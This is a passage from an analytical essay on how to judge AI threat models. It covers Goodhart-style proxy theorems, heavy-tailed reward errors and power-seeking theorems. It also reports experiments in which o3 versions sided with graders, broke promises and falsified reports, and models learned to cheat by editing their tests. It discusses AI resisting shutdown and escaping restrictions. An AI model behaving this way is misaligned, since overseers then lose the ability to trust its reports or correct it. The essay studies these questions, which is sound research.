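The derivation establishes the first of these. The second needs evidence that real labour markets resemble the model in the ways that matter. The third also covers rusting machinery, which the model leaves out. Each step up what Cartwright calls the "ladder of abstraction" makes the lesson apply to more cases and gives it more ways to be false. She accuses some Chicago economists of climbing too far by taking conclusions about people with rational expectations far from the models that yield them and using them to warn governments against trying to improve social welfare.

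Chin's flowchart for gradual loss of control has the same ambiguity. It could mean that people with no wages and no other income cannot afford to live, which is hard to dispute, or that people whose labour nobody needs lose their power over society. The second claim is far more important and needs separate evidence, for example about the political influence of retired people.

### Can robustness tests answer the charge?

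Modellers who worry about structural assumptions often turn to robustness tests like Levins's. Cartwright objects that the models tested usually differ only slightly, so all of them may be far from the real case. She also calls it a "dicey" inductive inference to conclude that a result will hold in the real situation because it held in these models. She adds that modellers often use the name "robustness" for a different practice, adding further causes to the model. This can help to show whether anything learned from the model applies elsewhere, but it doesn't settle which of the possible lessons applies.

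Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend the practice in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They sort assumptions by purpose, and their main example is the economist Paul Krugman's model of why industry clusters in one place.

| Assumption | Purpose | Example from Krugman's model |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | To describe the cause under study | Moving manufactured goods costs money |
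| Galilean | To remove another cause | Moving farm goods costs nothing |
| Tractability | To make the mathematics manageable | A fixed share of each shipment melts on the way |

Krugman's model has two identical regions. Farm workers can't move between them, but factory workers can. Firms that produce on a large scale save on transport by locating where most customers are, and workers prefer to live where more firms sell their goods, so a region with more firms and workers attracts still more of both. Competition discourages this clustering, because a firm in the less crowded region has fewer rivals and can still sell to the farm workers there. Industry clusters when large-scale production cuts costs a lot, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap.

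Krugman made the unrealistic assumption that goods melt in transit so that he could avoid modelling a transport industry, and he chose a formula for consumers' tastes for convenience. Ottaviano and colleagues later replaced both, using a different formula for tastes and a linear transport cost, and the main results still held. Kuorikoski and colleagues think this agreement is informative because the new assumptions, though no more realistic, distort the economy in different ways. If the modeller has no reason to expect two false assumptions to bias the result in the same direction, a result that holds under both probably comes from what the models share, which here is the assumption that transport costs something.

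The result did change when Ottaviano and Thisse also made farm goods costly to move. Industry could then remain in both regions even when manufactured goods were cheap to transport. Kuorikoski and colleagues don't regard this as a defect in Krugman's model, because the change revealed a further cause. That is fair if the aim is to understand one cause, but the omission would be a serious error for someone using the model to predict where factories would go in a country where food is expensive to transport.

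Their defence answers part of Cartwright's charge. By varying tractability assumptions, modellers can find out whether a result comes from the cause they meant to study, but not whether that cause operates in the real world. Kuorikoski and colleagues leave open whether economists vary their assumptions enough. They also mention a case in which the variation missed the assumption that mattered. Many models of evolution gave the result that selection between groups of organisms has no effect, and the philosopher William Wimsatt traced this result to a hidden assumption that all the models shared.

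### Replacing a false assumption with a truer one

Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, points out that modellers know how to correct some of their tractability assumptions. The equations for predators and prey allow half a fish, but ecologists have other equations that count whole animals. Newton calculated each planet's orbit as if no other planet existed, because nobody yet had the mathematics to include the planets' pull on one another. In both cases, putting in the truer assumption and seeing what changes, which philosophers call de-idealisation, is a better test than trying several false ones.

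Randomly varying an assumption that has a single best version can mislead. Changing the strength of gravity makes predictions of planetary orbits wrong, but that doesn't count against the theory, because gravity has one known strength. Fuller would reserve robustness tests for assumptions with no single best version, such as how much people care about fairness, which varies by person and situation. Following this advice, a modeler would look up whether AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities before release and put the answer in the threat model, but would try a wide range of values for how fast AI will improve over the next decade.

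Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that a modeller can justify an idealised model without a complete description of what it represents, by showing that the model comes close to something more realistic in the respects that matter for the purpose. A stick figure, for example, is close enough to a person for studying how people swing their arms when they walk, but useless for studying their facial expressions. Luo and Chua are replying to some philosophers' objection that modellers can never remove every false assumption, because nobody has a complete description of anything.

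They describe several ways of doing this in physics. The simplest is to restore what the model left out and see when it matters. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas, with *R* a constant. It treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both errors:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

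Here *a* stands for the attraction between molecules and *b* for the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 77 °C in a 25-litre container, both equations give a pressure of about 1.16 bar. In a 0.2-litre container, the ideal law gives 146 bar and the corrected one gives 94. The van der Waals equation is still false, since it treats molecules as hard spheres, but it shows where the simpler law is safe to use.

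Sometimes an assumption can't be corrected by adding a term. Physicists first derived black holes from Einstein's equations by assuming perfect symmetry. The solutions contained a singularity, where gravity becomes infinitely strong and the theory breaks down. For a long time people suspected that the symmetry was responsible, but the equations were too hard to solve without it. Penrose and Hawking used a different kind of mathematics that didn't require solving them, and proved that singularities occur without the symmetry as long as gravity somewhere bends even outgoing light inwards. This condition was a new assumption that needed justifying, and later work showed that such regions form under quite general conditions.

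Luo and Chua also count it in a model's favour if its predictions keep getting closer to measurements as researchers refine it. A single success is weak evidence, but a long record is stronger and also shows how large the remaining errors are and where they occur. Nobody can build such a record for AI catastrophes, but researchers can build one for individual steps, for example by measuring how often AI systems break into a test network and comparing the results with a forecast.

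### Credible worlds

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that the best models in his field isolate anything. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), he describes them as imaginary worlds the modeller has built, not as simplified pictures of the real one. Readers learn about the real world from an imaginary one by induction, much as they might learn about one city from another. They can be more confident in what they infer if it is easier to believe that the imaginary world could have been real.

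One of Sugden's examples is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Suppose owners value their cars at anywhere from nothing to £20,000, with every value equally common, and a buyer values each car at 50% more than its owner does. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of £10,000, owners offer only the cars they value below £10,000. The average car on sale is then worth £5,000 to its owner and £7,500 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay £10,000. The same happens at every other price, so the market collapses even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If owners knew as little as buyers, the average car would be worth £10,000 to an owner and £15,000 to a buyer, and they would trade.

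His other example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Pennies and dimes, which stand for two groups of people, occupy some of the squares of an eight-by-eight board. The rule sets a minimum share of each coin's neighbours that must be of its own type, say a third. The player moves each coin that falls short to the nearest square where it would meet the minimum. Sharply separated blocks usually form, even though the rule doesn't require most of a coin's neighbours to be of its own type. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

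Both authors claim that a pattern occurs in the world, that certain causes operate there, and that these causes produce the pattern. Their models support only the third claim. Sugden notes that Akerlof gives no evidence that sellers of nearly new cars know much more than buyers. Akerlof does discuss guarantees, brand names and other institutions that protect buyers, but he doesn't show that the used-car market lacks them. If it has them, they may prevent the effect the model describes.

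Sugden is probably right about how economists come to believe their models. But credibility has a weakness as a test for threat models, because a skilful writer can make an unlikely disaster very believable. A credible world is good evidence that something could happen but weak evidence that it will. Sugden's standard does exclude some models. In *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, Sugden (2023) criticises economists who start with a puzzling fact and search for any assumptions, however unrealistic, that make it fit standard theory. He sees little or no scientific value in this, and matching the fact is not enough to make the exercise credible-worlds modelling. The same objection applies to a threat model built by starting with the catastrophe and picking assumptions that lead to it.

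Not every modeller claims to describe the world. *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009) distinguishes Sugden's and Cartwright's views from a third, which treats modelling as "conceptual exploration" that may later contribute to a real explanation. Many modellers see their own work this way. A theorem about idealised agents can be valuable as exploration, but anyone who uses it to argue that real AI systems are dangerous needs evidence for that claim about the world.

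### Five questions for a threat model

The five questions below form an audit of a threat model. They combine Levins's and Cartwright's tests with advice from Fuller and from Luo and Chua on how to replace assumptions, though Levins and Cartwright did not write a checklist themselves.

1. **What exactly is the conclusion, and how strong is it?** "Losing skills can prolong unemployment" is a much weaker claim than "losing skills explains most long-term unemployment in Britain", and the second needs far more evidence. The answer should also make clear how abstract the lesson is meant to be.

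2. **What does the model omit, and what does it state falsely?** The list should include assumptions that the author never wrote down. Akerlof says openly that his cars and traders are unrealistic. That the market has no effective guarantees is easier to overlook.

3. **Does the model contain the parts that the argued mechanism needs?** The text around a model often describes a richer process than the model does. Pissarides argues that employers respond to lost skills by opening fewer jobs, and his model includes that response. If he had fixed the number of jobs, the model could not have supported his argument. A process that would create, strengthen or prevent the harm, but is absent from the model, is a missing mechanism.

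4. **Does the conclusion survive when someone replaces each false assumption?** If it does, the assumption is a harmless simplification for that conclusion. If not, it is an essential assumption. Changing one thing at a time is not always enough. Suppose a burglar needs five minutes inside a house, a strong lock would delay him by ten, and the police arrive ten minutes after he sets off an alarm by touching the door. He succeeds against the lock alone and against the alarm alone, but the two together stop him.

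5. **Are the assumptions that cannot be replaced true of the target?** No amount of work on the model can settle this. Where there is no evidence from the world, the threat model supports only a conditional claim, that the harm would follow if the assumption were true.

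## Proxy goals pursued to the extreme

A school that cares about education can measure test scores, and a university department that cares about good research can count publications. Such a measure is a proxy, which covers only part of what people value. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a department that tries to maximise its publication count. At first its members do more research, but their time is limited, and eventually they publish the same paper repeatedly with small changes. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Marilyn Strathern popularised the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

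In the corresponding threat model for AI, developers give a powerful system a goal that omits something people value. The system pursues the goal so thoroughly that it destroys whatever the goal omits, including, in the worst version, the conditions people need to stay alive.

### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this story into mathematics. A human builds a robot to improve the world, and they make these assumptions:

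- People value *L* attributes of the world, such as health or beauty. Each attribute is a number with a lowest possible value.
- People's utility, *U*, depends on all *L* attributes and rises when any of them rises.
- One resource limit covers everything. Each state of the world has a cost, *C*, which rises with every attribute, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible.
- The robot's goal is a proxy that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The proxy rises when any of those *J* attributes rises.
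- The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it forever if it has no maximum.
- People never change the proxy or switch the robot off.

They proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Suppose the proxy includes happiness but omits beauty, and the world has settled with beauty above its minimum. The robot could lower beauty slightly and use the freed resources to increase happiness. This would raise the proxy, so the world could not have settled.

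Neth gives a numerical example. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, neither of which can fall below 0. Utility is *x* + *y*, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If both start at 3, utility is 6, and the best possible state has both at about 3.32. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, so utility falls to 4.25.

That loss is hardly a catastrophe, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unlimited losses. The robot will push people below any level of utility, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if every sufficiently large change to the world either breaks the resource limit or takes utility below the chosen level. If beauty can fall to −10 in the example, the robot gives up ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, and utility drops to −5.68.

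Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy. In a simulation, utility rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

### Which assumptions carry the result

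The table changes one assumption at a time in Neth's example. Happiness and beauty start at 3 each, so utility starts at 6.

| Original assumption | Replacement | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | 4.25 |
| Happiness and beauty share resources | Each has its own limit of 4 | 7, because the robot gains nothing by lowering beauty |
| The proxy omits beauty | The proxy is happiness plus beauty | 6.64, the best possible |
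| The robot optimises without limit | It stops when the spare resources run out | 6.58 |
| Beauty can fall to 0 | Beauty cannot fall below 2.5 | 6.34 |

The loss depends on all four assumptions, because replacing any one of them removes it. Shared resources and omitted attributes are easy to defend as realistic, since land that holds a data centre cannot also grow wheat, and nobody has ever written down everything people value. Unlimited optimisation is much harder to defend, because the theorem does not establish how much optimisation it takes to make people worse off. Neth stresses that these are results about the long run.

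A NeurIPS reviewer summarized the main theorem of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) roughly as follows: an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. This resembles Cartwright's complaint about models with their results built in, and it is right about the size of the disaster, which comes from assuming that an attribute can fall very far. But the robot moves towards the disaster because of the competition for resources, which is the mechanism the model is meant to study.

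Neth objects that the condition in the main theorem is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee any loss when the omitted attributes cannot fall far. Neth also considers it too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with the result about final states, this implies that the robot eventually makes things worse.

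Actual Balance is a better premise for a threat model because people can judge it directly. If the omitted attribute is the number of living humans, almost everyone would accept it. They could still doubt that a developer's goal would omit human survival entirely, or that the system would ever come close to maximizing its proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two ways people can intervene. People can require the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. They can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, but that alone isn't enough, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before anyone reacted. If the robot is slow and wastes nothing, people can keep gaining for a while by choosing a proxy made of the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they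 use. People eventually reach the best possible state if they combine regular updates with a ban on changing omitted attributes.

The theorem therefore also depends on the proxy staying fixed. Neth replies that these remedies require people to measure the things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. It is also hard to forbid a robot from changing attributes that nobody has listed. These are good reasons to doubt that the remedies are guaranteed to work, but they do not restore the original theorem, because real developers do revise goals, even if imperfectly.

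*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives some support to the general idea with a quite different model. Its proxy omits nothing but mistakenly gives a small reward for a step on the way to the real goal. In an invented example, if reaching the goal earns 1,000 points and reaching it again takes 10,000 moves, the agent earns 0.1 points per move. If the proxy gives 1 point per move for waiting at the intermediate step, the agent scores highest by waiting there forever. This model needs no shared resources, so the failure of proxies is more robust than one theorem suggests. But both models assume an agent that fully maximises its proxy.

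### When the proxy contains random error

A proxy can also be wrong without leaving out any particular attribute. Suppose an employer gives each job applicant a score equal to the applicant's true value, *V*, plus an error, *E*. If *V* and *E* are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, an applicant who scores 10 has an expected value of 5. That is half the score, but the employer still gets an outstanding worker on average, and higher scores still predict better workers.

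The answer changes if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The probability of an error above *x* then shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. If *E* follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, and *V* is unchanged, an applicant who scores 10 has an expected value of about 0.4. One who scores 100 has an expected value of about 0.04, because beyond a certain point a higher score indicates only a larger error.

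A very high score usually comes from a good applicant with a lucky error when errors are normally distributed, and from an ordinary applicant with an enormous error when they are heavy-tailed. Similarly, two strangers with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall, but if they have a combined wealth of ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) traces the strength of Goodhart's law to these tails. Under independence, the employer in the example at worst does no better than by choosing at random. That would waste the employer's effort, but it is much less harmful than the destruction in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

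Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the true value and the error are independent. They found that with normal distributions the true value still grows with the score, however value and error are correlated, as long as the value varies more than the error. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between score and value among the top scorers shrinks to zero.

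Their condition on the variances matters. When *V* and *E* are normal with mean 0, the expected value at a score of *m* is

*m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Take *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, so that worse applicants tend to get larger errors in their favour. An applicant who scores 10 then has an expected value of −2.5, and higher scores mean worse applicants. No heavy tail is needed.

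Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which low values go with large errors. As the score rises, the true value falls to its minimum of zero, and it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. With one choice of scale, raising the cut-off to 10 leaves an expected value of roughly 1/100 for a heavier tail and 1/1,000 for a lighter one. When errors are independent of value, heavier tails are worse. The harm from a proxy therefore depends on both the tail of its error and whether the options with the largest errors tend to be bad.

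In most of these variants people get much less than the score indicates, so the disappointment is robust in Levins's sense. The destruction is fragile because it depends on high scores coinciding with low value. This happens when the score and the value compete for resources, as in the robot's world, or when the errors favour bad options.

### Penalties for moving away from the original model

Developers have a common safeguard against bad proxies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing from the language model's original behaviour. Training aims to maximise

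E[*U*] − *β* × *D*

where E[*U*] is the average score, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities of the model's outputs differ from the old ones, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that a model that stays close to its original behaviour won't find the reward model's worst mistakes.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this hope can fail if scores are heavy-tailed. A language model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score.

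For example, suppose that the original model scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³ when *t* is large. Changing it so that one answer in 100,000 scores above a million raises the average score by at least 10, but the divergence from the original is only about 0.0003. If the scores followed a normal distribution with variance 1, raising the average by 10 would take a divergence of at least 50, so the penalty would be hard to avoid. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the score, the higher average brings almost no extra value.

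Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic" because the trained model is no more useful than the original, not because it causes a disaster. They proved only that such models exist, and training may not produce them. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence would grow together, which could still allow real improvement.

When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the penalty works. As developers relax it, the expected true value grows without limit, provided that the true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore looked at the scores from two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of text and, for the larger model, on 16,000 texts from a chat model as well. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1%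 of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13.

That is reassuring about tails but not about proxies in general. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues trained language models against small reward models and found that true quality eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors are not independent of the value.

They give an example in which the true values follow a normal distribution and the reward model makes errors only about mediocre answers, those with a value between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, but they are large. The answers with the very highest scores therefore come almost entirely from the mediocre group, and their expected value never exceeds 1. A developer who checked only for heavy tails and average bias would find nothing wrong.

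The reassuring result therefore requires independence, an assumption that is probably false for real reward models. Developers can protect against heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap introduces its own errors. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### The argument for extinction

None of these models includes human extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) asks what a model would need to help assess an argument for that outcome. It defines "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that almost any goal leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme, and takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

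They explain their method with a rocket example. Alice says that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob replies that it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still predicts a hit, but it is useless for judging Bob's argument. A useful model must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a model that meets them may still lack something else it needs, such as the Moon's diameter.

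The argument for extinction has four steps. People will specify their values imperfectly. A system with a mistaken goal then has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource, a step closely related to the claim that power is a means to most goals. Humans depend on those surroundings, so extreme disruption kills them. And a sufficiently powerful system can get round any restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues derive one condition from each step (NC1 to NC4) and add two general ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model meets few of them:

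| Condition on the model | Does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model meet it? |
|---|---|
| NC0: its makers tried to represent the real problem reasonably accurately | Arguably. They built it to study incomplete goals, though in very little detail |
| NC1: concepts such as "human" or "happy" are not basic items | No. Each thing people value is simply a number |
| NC2: the agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | Partly. It can run down any attribute, but it cannot alter itself, its goal or the resource limit |
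| NC3: some outcome stands for human extinction | Only if someone gives that label to an attribute's lowest value |
| NC4: there is a way round restrictions, through other agents, copies of the system, tampering or effects nobody foresaw | No. The robot is alone, and the rules are outside its reach |
| Solvability: experts can find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal | Yes. Short proofs cover every outcome that matters |

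These simplifications affect the conclusion in different ways. Attributes are basic items in the model, so the robot never misunderstands the ones in its proxy. This hides a danger, because a real system told to make people smile might produce millions of pictures of smiling faces. Leaving out other agents hides both a danger and a safeguard, because others could help the robot get round its restrictions, but a government or rival system could also stop it.

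Kovarik and colleagues argue that a model must also be simple enough to solve, but each of the other conditions seems to make it more complicated. The real world meets all the other conditions, but nobody can calculate the best strategy for pursuing a goal in it. Experts can solve various toy problems and some variants of poker, but they can't solve any of the environments that Kovarik and colleagues list to show how the other conditions differ. Experiments are the alternative, but they might require building systems that would be dangerous if the hypothesis were true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

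This conclusion is rightly tentative, because they argue that the conditions add complexity but do not prove that no solvable model can meet them all. Their hypothesis also concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. That limit may be unreachable in practice, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still expect every real AI system to stop far short of it.

They also allow that researchers could split the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. This seems the best way out of the dilemma, and it resembles what Levins recommended to biologists who could not solve a hundred equations at once. Separate models could examine whether training produces systems that pursue proxies, whether pursuing a proxy uses up what the proxy omits, and whether a system can escape its restrictions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem usefully answers the second question, and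 it doesn't matter that it leaves out extinction. The answers are hard to combine, though, because one experiment may show a system pursuing a proxy and another may show a system escaping, but a catastrophe requires a single system that could do both in the same circumstances.

Kovarik and colleagues also reply to the idea of updating the proxy. A system that people repeatedly correct with feedback may come to aim at their long-term approval, which is itself a proxy. Researchers can already study whether training produces anything like this.

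### Evidence from trained systems

AI systems have exploited bad proxies for years. In a well-known case from 2016, a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting them and never finished the course. Such cases show that a system can score well without doing what its designers wanted, but not whether it was aiming at the score or had picked up a habit that happened to score well.

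*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this difference. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which an AI model represents its grader, the process that scores its output, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the AI model answers 4.

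*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account for OpenAI, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is a particular way of getting a high score. An AI model might reward hack without seeking reward, for example by always skipping difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeker might behave well because it believes that good behaviour scores highly.

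To measure reward-seeking, the researchers trained two copies of an AI model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of programming and users who preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If both copies adopt the style their grader prefers, their behaviour depends more on the grader than on the users. The documents had to describe the users' preferences too, because a model trained only on descriptions of the grader might reasonably assume that users want the same thing.

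They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their behavior in conflicts between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

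The researchers then tested whether an AI model would break a promise to finish its task. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needs the tool to complete its work. The table shows the share of cases in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
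|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to deceive. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

A further check used two AI models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, both of which had learned to cheat by editing the tests that scored them. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original gpt-oss-120b. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The researchers also trained three AI models, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership, and the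 method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. However, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests.

These results are good evidence that training can produce a system whose behaviour depends on the grader, even against its developers' wishes. They come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so they don't show how common the problem is, especially after safety training. The method also depends on models accepting invented documents as true. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the paper's authors expects that this may stop working with more capable models.

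A reader in the same discussion quotes a less worrying result from Anthropic. Its researchers suppressed the internal representation of being graded in its model Claude and found mainly superficial changes, such as in style and presentation, and no severe increase in bad behaviour. Awareness of a grader may therefore affect behaviour much less in a finished product than in a version of o3 without safety training.

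The findings by Højmark and colleagues support the threat model's premise that a trained system may pursue something other than what people value. They also complicate Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's picture of a fixed list of attributes. A reward-seeker's target changes with the grader, so people can improve its behaviour by grading better, as the drop from 87% to 9% suggests. But it has no such reason to behave well when it believes nobody is grading it. The 2020 model cannot represent this danger because its robot behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching.

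The experiments provide no evidence for unlimited optimisation. A system that breaks a promise in order to finish a programming task is done once the tests pass, and it does not need to take resources from anything else. The theorem's conclusion holds only for a system that keeps increasing its proxy long after the gains have become tiny, like the robot that gave up ten units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness. Without evidence that developers will build such a system, the theorem supports only the conditional claim that it would be disastrous to build one, give it an incomplete goal and never correct it.

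## Theorems that say agents tend to seek power

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot destroys beauty because its goal leaves beauty out and beauty uses up resources. Omohundro (2007) had already predicted a similar conflict whatever the goal contains. He argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals can behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. His opening example is a chess-playing robot. It can't win games after someone turns it off, and extra computers would help it play, so without special precautions it will resist being turned off and try to break into other machines.

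### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones, and called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's candidates are staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent that only wants to calculate the digits of pi could use any amount of matter to build computers. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, if checking had no downside for it.

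Bostrom cautioned that extra intelligence doesn't help an agent if that intelligence uses more resources than it brings in. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a rock, fixes itself there for life and then digests part of its own brain. Expansion may also not be worthwhile for an agent that has equally powerful rivals or lacks efficient technology for gathering resources. The case for unlimited expansion applies mainly to a superintelligence that nobody can oppose.

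Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Money helps with most things people want, and most people work for it, but few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument, depends on the claim that AI systems would seek power even by harming people or breaking the law.

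### Turner and colleagues' model

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents theorems about agents that have no drives and simply maximise reward. It responds to sceptics who had objected that people fear power-seeking because they project human drives onto machines.

The theorems use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total.

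Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

(1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward an optimal policy earns from *s* onwards, and E averages over the reward functions that the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

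Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two permanent end states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three end states, its power is 3/4.

The main theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" has a special meaning. A reward function's permutations are all the ways of assigning its rewards to the states. An option is optimal for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour that option as favour the alternative.

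Suppose an agent must choose among shutdown and two other end states, A and B, and that only the end state matters in the long run. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1.

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

Shutdown is best in two of the six permutations, or one third. The proof of the general result uses swaps. For every permutation in which shutdown is best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A gives one in which A is best, and swapping those of shutdown and B gives one in which B is best. With 999 other end states and no equal rewards, shutdown is best in one permutation in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands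 of others reachable.

The result is not true by definition, because the path that gives more power can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to three end states and the other leads to only two of those three. The first path gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal with probability 2/3 because it reaches the two shared end states sooner.

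### Dreamland

The count depends on how many states the modeller uses to represent each possibility. If the modeller replaces shutdown in the example with three end states that are just as harmless to people, there are five end states in total. If their rewards all differ, a harmless state has the highest reward in three fifths of the permutations. The same reasoning that implied the agent would avoid shutdown now implies it would head for a harmless state, even though the world being modelled has not changed.

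Thorstad calls his version of this Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely among its many states but can never leave, and each state consists of some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

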